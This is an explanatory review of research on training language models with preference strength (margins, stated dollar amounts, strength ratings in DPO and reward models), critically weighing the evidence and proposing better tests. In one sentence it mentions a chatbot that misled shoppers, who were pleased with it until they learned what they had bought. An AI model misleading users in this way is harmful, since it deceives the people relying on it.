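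Dividing by each person's standard deviation limits exaggeration but doesn't stop it. Alice would gain nothing by doubling every amount. But if she claimed $20 for the 10% of pairs she most wanted to win, her preferences on those pairs would have three times the influence, and her other preferences would have less. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that people can sometimes gain by lying under any rescaling that doesn't simply obey one person and never picks an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

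Binary labels are open to manipulation too. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who give only choices but can choose as if they had different values. The researchers prove that a single dishonest annotator can make one existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. They also prove that any method that never rewards dishonesty can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average value with *k* annotators.

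Their remedy is to estimate each annotator's values separately and take the median, which one extreme report can barely change. Under further assumptions, annotators then gain little by lying, and the model approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. But a sincere extreme preference also has little effect on the median. In the cake example, the median strength is 1 in favour of X, so the person with the allergy loses again.

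How much exaggeration to expect depends on who gives the feedback. Hired annotators who will never use the model have little reason to distort their feedback. Users who rate answers in a product they rely on have more reason to, as do campaigners who want a chatbot to favour their side. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that people are more likely to be truthful when they must give up time, money or reputation to express a strong preference. Charging annotators the amounts they name would discourage exaggeration but give more influence to those who can afford to pay.

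## Does training on preference strength give models that serve people better?

Models trained on preference strength often score better with automated judges, but the experiments don't show that these models help people better. Some of the gains were no larger than those from training changes that don't use preference strength. In one experiment, people chose between whole models, but the researchers didn't train a language model.

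### Early tests on reward models

While building its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, Meta trained reward models with margins of different sizes and checked how often each one gave the higher score to the answer that annotators had chosen. Margins helped most on pairs where one answer was clearly better. With the larger margins, the reward model's scores matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but on only 54.3% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Overall agreement was about the same with smaller margins (63.0%) as with larger ones (62.9%).

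A reward model that predicts annotators' choices more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better chat model. Meta had people compare its finished chat models with competitors on more than 4,000 prompts, but didn't include a version trained without margins. Meta's researchers warned that margins push reward scores towards the extremes, and that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this.

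Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 but, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, still favoured clear preferences in a cruder way, by removing pairs with similar answers before training the reward model. The paper reports that margins helped less as the data grew, but gives no figures. This may be because a larger dataset left less overfitting for margins to reduce, or because it let the reward model infer preference strength from the choices.

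*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) offers more direct evidence about overfitting. It used a group of reward models to estimate preference strengths. Training loss fell faster on the pairs with the strongest preferences than on the rest, while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Adding only a margin brought minor improvements on the strongest pairs because the gaps between the two responses were already large. Soft labels, which treat each choice as less than certain, kept the loss from falling too quickly, and combining them with margins worked especially well. Since reward models supplied the strengths, these gains came from using the existing choices better, not from new information from people.

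### Training on the amounts people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments comparing plain DPO with cardinal DPO, which trains on stated amounts. The first was the test in which annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Each method adjusted only one number, the proportion in which the two models were mixed.

With only that number to adjust, plain DPO favours whichever model wins on more prompts, and cardinal DPO favours the one with the larger total of stated amounts. The two methods disagree when one large improvement outweighs two small ones, which happened in 48 of the 401 cases. Whitfill and Slocum counted a pick as correct if the annotator preferred that model or was indifferent. By that measure, cardinal DPO was correct in 44 of the 48 cases and plain DPO in 16. Those figures add up to 60, so the annotator must have been indifferent in 12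 cases. In the other 36, cardinal DPO picked the preferred model 32 times and plain DPO four times.

However, the annotators who named the amounts also judged the models. Someone who has just valued one correction at $5 and two others at $1 each has already mostly compared the models, and may want to choose one consistent with those amounts. It is also a limitation that nobody used the chosen model for a task of their own.

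In the second experiment, the researchers trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated preferences. A reward model scored both answers in each pair. Cardinal DPO trained on the difference between the two scores, and plain DPO only on which score was higher. The same reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Cardinal DPO's gain in average score over the starting model was about 50% larger than plain DPO's. Its average score was higher after 2,000 training steps than plain DPO's was after more than 14,000.

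Cardinal DPO's advantage was greatest on strong preferences and almost absent on weak ones, so the experiment shows that the method can use preference strengths well when they are exactly right. But the judge compared the two methods on the same scale it used to assign those strengths, and only Cardinal DPO was trained on them. Real annotators make errors in the amounts they name, and simulated preferences cannot show whether those amounts reflect what people need.

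The third experiment used the same training recipe with the annotators' real amounts.

| Measure | Plain DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the annotator's chosen answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
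| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal DPO prioritises the improvements that matter most. Their results are consistent with this explanation but support it only weakly. Weighting the test by stated amounts favours a method trained on such amounts. The importance ratings are a more independent check because they came from the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by that measure cardinal DPO led by three points. On pairs that differed in substance, however, both trained models favoured the rejected answer more often than the chosen one.

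The style figures exactly match six out of nine and five out of nine, so the 11-point difference may depend on very few pairs. Whitfill and Slocum report neither the number of pairs nor margins of error for this table. The results also varied greatly with β, the constant that scales DPO's implicit rewards. Cardinal DPO favoured the annotator's choice 65.0% of the time when β was 0.01, 51.6% when it was 0.1 and 34.0% when it was 0.25. Plain DPO never did better than cardinal DPO in these runs, but when β was 0.25 even cardinal DPO ranked about two-thirds of held-out pairs backwards, so it is hard to call that model well trained.

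On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with responses judged by a model, cardinal DPO won about 55% more often than plain DPO, though both lost more than 94% of the time. The two scored almost the same on tests with fixed answers. Cardinal DPO scored 33.7% and plain DPO 33.3% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and they scored 56.4% and 56.7% on MMLU, which covers general knowledge. These tests didn't show that cardinal DPO corrected more of the errors that people would pay most to avoid.

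### Training on which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO-PoP, which uses the reward gap of a weaker preference as the margin for a stronger one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. AI judges had scored every answer in that dataset, and the researchers used the score differences to decide which of two preferences was stronger.

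One version of the method chooses comparisons by equal sampling. The other uses random matching, which trains the model more often on strong preferences. The table compares both versions with plain DPO and three simpler methods.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | RewardBench | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
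| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, equal sampling | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random matching | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The win rate is the share of prompts on which UltraRM, a larger reward model, scored the method's answer higher than plain DPO's. On AlpacaEval, a model judge compares each answer with a stored reference answer, and the figures here are adjusted for such judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

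Random matching had the highest win rate, but it led the score-difference margin by about one point, and each figure had a margin of error of about one point. Its lead on AlpacaEval was clearer. When the researchers repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, random matching won 63% of the time and the score-difference margin won 59%.

The table also shows a trade-off between discrimination (picking the preferred answer in a pair) and generation (writing good answers). Equal sampling was about eight points more accurate than any other method, but its answers beat plain DPO's less often than random matching's answers did. Its gain in accuracy came from weak preferences, and it did worse on strong ones. On RewardBench, it had the best score for ordinary chat, 87.7, and the worst for reasoning, 69.8.

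A model can become more accurate but less useful because accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose a model starts ranking ten more tidy lists above equally correct paragraphs, as people prefer, but also ranks three more pancake recipes that don't work above ones that do. It has a net gain of seven correct rankings but is worse at helping people cook. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that equal sampling leads models to overfit to noisy weak preferences in this way.

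They also offer a theoretical argument. They derive an upper limit on how often a classifier trained with margins will be wrong on new pairs. It increases with

√(1/*m*₁² + 1/*m*₂² + … + 1/*m*ₙ²)

where each *m* is the margin for one training pair. A pair with a margin of 0.1 adds 100 to the sum, while a pair with a margin of 1 adds only 1, so a dataset full of weak preferences has a much looser limit. But the proof assumes a linear reward function and fixed positive margins, neither of which DPO-PoP has, and the researchers treat it only as a source of intuition.

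Which loss looks best also depends on whether the test measures discrimination or generation. Chittepu and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues got better reward models from weighting pairs by strength than from using strength as a margin. In the DPO tests above, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy, but the margin method's win rate was 7.6 points higher.

In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's judgments of which preference was stronger. Random matching won 62.2% of the time against plain DPO, compared with 56.9% for the score-difference margin. The AlpacaEval figures were closer, at 11.1% and 10.4%, and all the methods were within a point of one another on RewardBench. This comparison changed both the loss and the source of the strength judgments, since the margin method still used UltraFeedback's scores. If GPT-4.1 is a better judge than the models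 that supplied those scores, DPO-PoP would have had an advantage unrelated to its loss.

### Training on people's strength ratings

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports tests that used human ratings of preference strength from NVIDIA's HelpSteer data. The full method combines strength margins with an estimated noise level for each prompt. It also measures rewards per token, so that long answers don't have an outsized effect.

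Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3 and compared its answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the same data. They used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the judge on two separate sets of prompts, and GPT-4.1 as the judge on AlpacaEval.

| Method | Uses strength ratings | Win rate over DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate over DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
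| Plain DPO | No | – | – | 16.4% |
| DPO with strength margins | Yes | 58.1% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| ODPO | Yes | 55.5% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| Soft targets (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | 48.9% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| SimPO | No | 61.0% | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Full method without noise levels | Yes | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Full method | Yes | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The full method did best on every measure. Its answers were slightly shorter than plain DPO's, so a judge's preference for longer answers doesn't explain its wins. Plain DPO was also a reasonable baseline, since it beat the untrained starting model 59.4% of the time on the 800 prompts. The full method beat that model 70.1% of the time. Khorasani and colleagues chose this version of the method using the 400 prompts, so the 65.3% on the other 800 is the fairer estimate.

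The strength ratings may explain little of this gain. Adding only strength margins to DPO gave a win rate of 54.8% on the 800 prompts (uncertainty range 51.4% to 58.2%) and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score. With a smaller 1-billion-parameter model, the same change gave win rates of 50.5% and 50.6% on the two sets, which is no better than a tie. SimPO, which measures rewards per token but doesn't use strength ratings, beat plain strength margins on both sets.

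The clearest improvement came from the noise levels. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the full method beat the version without them 57.7% of the time. The strength ratings help set the noise levels, so the ratings may contribute indirectly. The researchers didn't include the run needed to test this, which would keep the noise levels and per-token rewards but remove the ratings.

Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so part of any difference may be luck. On HelpSteer2, Khorasani and colleagues trained a closely related method six times with different learning rates and training lengths. Its win rate over the same DPO model ranged from 50.0% to 60.3%, a wider spread than the gain from adding strength margins. That test used only 224 prompts, so each win rate had an uncertainty of more than six points.

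The results for rival methods are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers didn't tune every method thoroughly. β-DPO, for example, won 57.6% of comparisons on HelpSteer2 with the smaller model but only 8.6% on the 400 HelpSteer3 prompts with the larger one, where its answers were more than twice as long as plain DPO's. The poor result on HelpSteer3 probably reflects poor settings, which may also have affected the soft targets to a lesser degree.

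### What do the judges reward?

UltraRM, the main judge of DPO-PoP, was trained on UltraFeedback, the same dataset that supplied the training pairs and their strengths. If the AI judges that scored that dataset favored a certain style, the trained models could learn that style and UltraRM could reward it. Chittepu and colleagues compared UltraRM with another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found that the two agreed on 69% of 512 prompts. A win rate of 62.4% is only 12.4 percentage points above a tie, so a consistent bias in the cases where judges disagree could account for the entire gain.

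The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with Skywork-Reward-V2, which hadn't been used to supply preference strengths. Random matching again came first, at 64.3%, followed by the score-difference margin at 62.8%. This makes it less likely that UltraRM's training data produced the result. But Skywork-Reward-V2 is also a reward model trained on preferences, so it may share some of the same biases.

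One of the paper's examples shows how strongly the judge, UltraRM, can favour a fuller answer. The prompt contained an angry review of a knitting book and asked whether the review was flattering or unflattering. Every model correctly answered "unflattering". UltraRM gave 5.06 to the random-matching model's full paragraph, which summarised the reviewer's complaints, and −2.28 to a one-sentence answer from the model trained with weights. Someone sorting thousands of reviews might well prefer the single sentence. Chittepu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate better writing, so it can't show how often UltraRM favours an answer that a user might not.

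*MixDPO* (2026) models differences in how strongly people's choices respond to quality. Its evaluation is similar, with GPT-4-Turbo comparing the trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The paper's justification is that AlpacaEval win rates correlate highly with human judgments. However, a judge that ranks chatbots of very different quality much as people do can still be unreliable when comparing two versions of one chatbot that differ mainly in style.

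The second measure in *MixDPO* is the average difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers in human-labelled pairs. *MixDPO* calls it human-grounded because people supplied the labels. But a larger difference only means that the model favours the chosen answer more strongly over the rejected one. Many margin methods aim to widen that difference, so they could score well on this measure even if the answers the model writes don't improve.

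Human raters can expose some of these problems. *TUR-DPO* (2026) describes a method that weights pairs by estimated uncertainty, without using reported strengths. Two raters judged 200 dialogue items and 200 summaries. Against the same strong baseline, TUR-DPO won 67.2% of the time on dialogue and 64.1% on summaries, while plain DPO won 64.7% and 60.5%. The differences between the two methods amount to about five and seven items. The researchers also found that model judges occasionally rewarded fluent claims with little support, which people marked down.

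Those errors matter most for intent. An automated judge may rate a confident answer about a medicine higher for the same reason a hurried annotator would, and a method trained on such preferences would then score higher for making the problem worse. Using human judges would solve only part of this. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, shoppers were as pleased with the misleading chatbot as with the honest one until they learned what they had bought.

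### Regularisation, reweighting or information about people?

When preference strength improves a model, the gain may come from regularisation (a constraint that reduces overfitting) or from giving more weight to reliable labels. Preference strength makes alignment more faithful only if training also benefits from information about how much each improvement matters to people.

Chittepu and colleagues' controls include a margin of 1 on every pair, which carries no information about preference strength. This constant margin beat plain DPO on 54.9% of prompts as judged by UltraRM and 59.4% as judged by Skywork-Reward-V2. It also ranked above weighting pairs by score difference under both judges. Margins based on the scores did better, at 61.3% under UltraRM, which suggests that the strength information helped.

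That advantage disappeared with longer training. After two passes through the data instead of one, the fixed margin had a win rate of 57.6% and the score-based margin 56.1%, while weighting by strength rose from 53.7% to 59.5%. The best of the three methods therefore shifted from the score-based margin to weighting by strength. The changes from one extra pass are as large as most of the gains that researchers credit to preference strength.

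Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO-PoP more directly by reversing each strength label with a probability of 50%, which made the labels uninformative. The version with equal sampling became slightly more accurate, so its eight-point gain didn't depend on the strength labels. They attribute that gain mainly to how they sampled the comparisons. Win rates fell for both versions, as did the correlation between reward gaps and score differences, so the labels seemed to help the models write better answers.

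Another test complicates that conclusion. This time, the researchers made errors more likely when two preferences were similar in strength, keeping the correct label with probability

σ(difference in strength / temperature)

They raised the temperature from 1 to 16 and found that performance held steady or improved slightly, which they describe as robustness to noise. But at a temperature of 16, a label is correct only 53% of the time when the difference is two points, and only 62% when it is eight. If the strengths were UltraFeedback score differences, these labels were close to random. Yet the win rate with random matching rose from 56% at a temperature of 1 to 59% at 16, and accuracy with equal sampling rose from 80.6% to 84.3%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that accurate strength labels produce the better answers.

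The number of training updates matters too. DPO-PoP normally makes twice as many as a single pass of DPO, because it uses each pair in more than one comparison. On the full dataset, random matching kept its lead when the other methods got two passes. With only 7,500 pairs, Chittepu and colleagues report that DPO-PoP won 77% of the time, against 60% for the score-based margin, but only when it used four or eight times as many comparisons as pairs. With one comparison per pair, and so roughly the same number of updates as the other methods, it won 57% of the time, less than the score-based margin. They suggest that one comparison per pair is too few to learn good margins. Longer training could also explain the improvement, and they didn't train the other methods for longer on this smaller dataset.

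AI judges supplied the strengths in these experiments, so even a clean result would be about AI judges. Whitfill and Slocum's third experiment and Khorasani and colleagues' tests used people's own strengths, but neither included the equivalent control. That control would be a run with the human strengths shuffled among the pairs, so that training used the same numbers without the information about each pair. The control matters because Kaufmann and colleagues found, on another dataset, that even a random ranking of strengths improved accuracy on held-out pairs.

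The best evidence that preference strengths add information about people is therefore still the 36 cases in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment in which the annotator had a preference and the amounts and win counts favored different models. The amounts clearly contained information that the choices lacked. But they reflected what annotators valued in answers to other people's questions, and the experiment couldn't show whether the people who asked those questions would have been better served.

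## What evidence would settle the question?

Each of the three claims needs its own test. Testing the measurement claim requires measuring the same preferences in several ways. Testing the intent claim requires tasks in which the researchers know what is at stake, and testing the training claim requires models that differ only in what they learned about preference strength. Existing studies come close to each test, but every study leaves out something essential.

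### Measuring the same preferences in several ways

Suppose 100 people judge the same 60 pairs of answers. For each pair, they rate how much better their choice is, name a price for the improvement, and decide whether this preference is stronger than their preference in another pair. Three weeks later they repeat all of this with the questions reworded and the pairs in a new order. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work also ask people to choose between lotteries and to set prices within a fixed budget.

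If all these methods measure one quantity, their results should correlate. Psychologists call this convergent validity, and they call a measure's correlation with itself over time test–retest reliability. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives rules of thumb of at least 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. A low correlation between two measures is hard to interpret, though, because they may measure different things or may both be noisy. The usual remedy is to divide by the highest correlation that such noisy measures could reach:

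corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and prices 0.49, the two would correlate at only √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 even if they measured exactly the same quantity. Correcting for this unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.45 to 0.80, which suggests that the two mostly measure the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.20 rises only to 0.36, which suggests that they mostly measure different things.

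Researchers should calculate these correlations across pairs within each person. Otherwise, people who give high ratings and high prices to everything would create a correlation unrelated to which of their preferences are stronger. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Someone who misreads an answer will probably both rate and price it wrongly that day, so comparing ratings from one session with prices from the other is safer.

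Research on attitudes to risk shows how such a test can turn out. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Average reliability was 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. Correlations between different types of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Two measures with those reliabilities could correlate at no more than 0.39, so they would fail the 0.5 rule even if they measured the same thing. But correcting a correlation of 0.1 for unreliability raises it to only 0.26, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Ratings of preference strength might likewise be fairly repeatable but correlate only weakly with prices.

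Participants should also report how sure they are of each choice and how important the question is. A corrected correlation of about 0.8 between ratings and prices would support the measurement claim if both also correlated more closely with each other than with confidence. A corrected correlation of about 0.3 would count against the claim, as would ratings that correlated more closely with confidence than with prices.

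The rewordings must keep the purpose of the question the same. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) had 198 people compare answers to personal questions. It gave one group default instructions and asked the other to choose as if they wanted to think the situation through and interpret it for themselves. If one person chose differently under the two instructions, her preferences might still be stable but depend on what she is trying to do.

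At least one measure should involve real money. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1979 experiment with goose-hunting permits, in which the prices hunters said they would accept were about 60% higher than the cash they actually accepted. A common way to encourage honesty is to draw a price at random and sell the item at that price to anyone who named at least that much. Buyers who misstate what the item is worth to them risk overpaying or missing a bargain. This method is awkward for chatbot answers, because someone who has read the better answer no longer needs to buy it. Researchers could instead sell something people would still need to buy after reading it, such as a working login page.

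Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to this test. They list the data each consistency check requires, including repeated items, reworded items and random presentation order. But they had to look for these in existing datasets, where people scored single items on one scale. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used pairs but measured strength in only one way.

Repeating every item would be expensive, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset. This might be worthwhile because when they removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

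### Setting the stakes in advance

To test whether strength tracks intent, researchers need to know how much each answer matters to the person judging it. Economists ensure this by assigning the values themselves. In *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, Vossler and McKee gave 264 students cards showing what a proposal would be worth to them, with values ranging from $1.50 to $9.50. Some cards gave an exact value and others a range. The students voted on whether to fund the proposal, so the researchers could check each vote against the card.

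People deviated least from their assigned values when asked a yes-or-no question about a single price, and more when asked about many prices. Asking for more detail can therefore also add noise. The results in *Are choice experiments reliable?* are more discouraging, because people with assigned values failed to make the choices that paid them most, and there was little evidence that real money helped.

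In a version for chatbots, participants could plan a dinner for a group that includes one guest who can't eat fish. Each participant earns $8 if every guest can eat the whole meal and $1 if the shopping list is in a sensible order. Participants compare pairs of menus that differ in one fault, rate how much better their choice is, and are paid according to how the menu they chose would turn out.

| Fault in the worse menu | True cost | Strength if it tracks the stakes | Strength if it tracks appearance |
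|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon as the main course | $8 | High | High |
| Stew with Worcestershire sauce, which usually contains anchovies | $8 | High | Low |
| Shopping list in no order | $1 | Low | Moderate |

Lowering the payment for a safe meal from $8 to $4 for some participants would show whether preference strength rises and falls with the stakes. If it does, and if the sauce draws stronger preferences than the untidy list, that would support the claim that preference strength captures what people intend. Stronger preferences about the list would weaken that claim.

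Another group should be told beforehand that the sauce contains fish. If only this group's preference strengths match the stakes, the rating scale works but ordinary annotators lack the necessary knowledge, and a developer could hire people who would spot the fault. If even the informed group gives similar strengths for the sauce and the list, hiring better-informed annotators won't solve the problem.

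An experimenter could get almost any result by choosing faults that everyone or nobody would notice. The faults should therefore come from a random sample of real model mistakes, and experts should estimate how serious each one is.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a simple driving game in the nearest study of AI training, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people how many points each event was worth, then asked them to choose between pairs of short paths. In one example, each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. One path can have more points so far than the other but make less progress towards the destination.

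The researchers shifted people's choices towards either standard by showing them the relevant totals or training them to calculate those totals, without changing the points. In some settings, changing the question alone was enough. What annotators mean by "prefer" can therefore change even when the stakes don't, so a test of the intent claim should use the instructions annotators normally receive. The test also needs preference strengths and hidden faults. The driving game had neither, because participants gave only choices and learned all the rules.

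Assigned stakes have a further limit. Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2010) compared real and hypothetical bids in an auction. People who were told what an item was worth to them bid much the same in both cases, but people who relied on their own values overstated them when no money was involved. A rating scale could therefore pass the dinner test and still fail when people judge answers to their own questions.

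### Judging answers after acting on them

A second test of the intent claim would therefore use people's own tasks. Before seeing any answers, each person writes down what would count as success, such as "customers can log in and strangers can't". She then compares two answers and rates how strongly she prefers one. The researchers pick one of the two at random for her to use. Later she reports whether she reached her goal, an expert checks the result where possible, and she rates both answers again.

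Assigning answers at random matters because people who strongly prefer an answer may also care more about the task and try harder. A person usually can't do the same task twice from a fresh start, so the researchers would compare success rates across many people. For example, among people with slight preferences, 62% might succeed with the answer they preferred and 60% with the other one. If the figures for strong preferences were 75% and 50%, stronger preferences would go with larger differences in success. If the difference were 2 points in both groups, preference strength would add no information beyond which answer people chose. If people with strong preferences did worse with the answer they preferred, training on strength would probably make matters worse.

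The second set of ratings would show changes of mind like those Liang and colleagues found among shoppers. But people may defend an answer because they have invested time in it, so these ratings can't replace the record of success.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran most of this experiment. They asked 126 people to solve maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, people chose which of two plans they expected to help them more, then received one at random. The researchers measured accuracy and speed, and used a statistical model from educational testing to separate the quality of a plan from the skill of the people using it.

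The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one trivia question about the film director Andrew Stanton, people preferred a plan that involved finding his "biggest box office hit". That phrase led five people to an irrelevant page, and only 67% of those using the plan answered correctly, compared with 100% of those using the other plan.

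These figures probably understate somewhat how well people judge the plans. Each plan had about seven attempts on average, so chance partly determined which plan counted as more helpful, and even a perfect judge would sometimes appear wrong. Another result doesn't have this weakness. Across thousands of attempts, people were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had personally preferred as with the one they had rejected.

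Balepur and colleagues didn't ask how strongly people preferred a plan, so strong preferences might still have predicted success even though preferences in general did not. The researchers also set the tasks, and looking up trivia is less personal than building a shop's website. Adding a strength rating would be a small change to a user study that cost $4,000.

### Shuffling the strengths

To test the training claim, researchers would train three sets of models from the same starting model on the same preference pairs. The first set would use the strengths people reported, the second would use those strengths shuffled among the pairs, and the third would use only the choices. Every pair would keep its original chosen and rejected answers.

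Suppose the pancake pair with the wrong milk has a strength of 3, and two pairs that differ only in layout have strengths of 1. After shuffling, one of the layout pairs might have the 3. The strengths are still 3, 1 and 1, so the average margin or weight is the same and any general effect on overfitting should be similar. Shuffling removes only the link between each strength and the pair it describes. If a model trained on the real strengths does better than one trained on the shuffled ones, that link must have helped.

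| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Real strengths beat both shuffled strengths and choices alone | Information about strength improves the model |
| Real and shuffled strengths do equally well, and both beat choices alone | The benefit comes from the form of the loss |
| Real strengths beat shuffled strengths but not choices alone | The strengths contain information, but the method's costs cancel the benefit |
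| All three do equally well | Any benefit is too small for the test to detect |

Only the result in the top row would support the training claim. Even then, the benefit might come from identifying reliable labels rather than from measuring how much each improvement matters. To check this, researchers could shuffle strengths only among pairs on which annotators agreed equally often. The shuffled strengths would still reflect agreement, so any advantage of the real strengths over the shuffled ones would have to come from something else.

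Kaufmann and colleagues came closest to this design. They trained some reward models with people's stated strengths, some with random rankings and some with choices alone. On RewardBench 2, stated strengths beat random rankings, but their small lead over choices alone could have been due to chance. This result resembles the third row of the table. Without the choices-only models, the strengths would have looked much more useful than they were. The random rankings weren't an exact shuffle of the stated strengths, because the method could rank stated strengths only when their ratings differed, which limited how many rankings it could build. Random rankings had no such limit, so they could do more harm.

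Kaufmann and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train a chatbot, and they leave tests with full language models to future work. They did train agents in simulations of walking, swimming and motorway driving, where the simulator supplied the preference strengths. Agents trained with preference strength tended to do better, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

Whitfill and Slocum did train a language model on the amounts people stated, but they did not train one on shuffled amounts. Neither study tested whether new users could do more with the resulting models.

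### How many users would it take?

In the final stage, new users would bring their own tasks and work with the models without knowing which was which. If each user can compare two models' help on the same task, the researchers can calculate a win rate. Equal models would each win 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need

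((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780 comparisons

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.5 and the square root are the standard deviations of a single result when the true win rate is 50% and 55%. The 0.05 is the difference to detect, and halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
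|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

This calculation assumes that every comparison is independent. If each user makes five comparisons and results from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the total rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,400 comparisons from 280 people.

Success at a person's own task is harder to measure because each person can test only one model. Someone who has already fixed her login page, for example, can't fix it again with another model. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% would therefore take about 1,565 people for each model, or nearly 4,700 for all three kinds of training.

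User studies of language models are often much smaller. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three coding agents on tasks the researchers assigned. A sample that size may be enough to reveal a large difference in satisfaction, but it is far too small to detect the modest gains that papers on margin-aware methods usually report.

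More users can't make up for too few training runs. Two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, for example because they processed the pairs in a different order. Suppose this typically shifts the win rate between two models by about 3 percentage points. A test with one model of each kind would have that uncertainty even with a million users, because it would only show which of those two models was better. Training five models of each kind would reduce the uncertainty to about 1.3 points, and the researchers could divide the same users among them.
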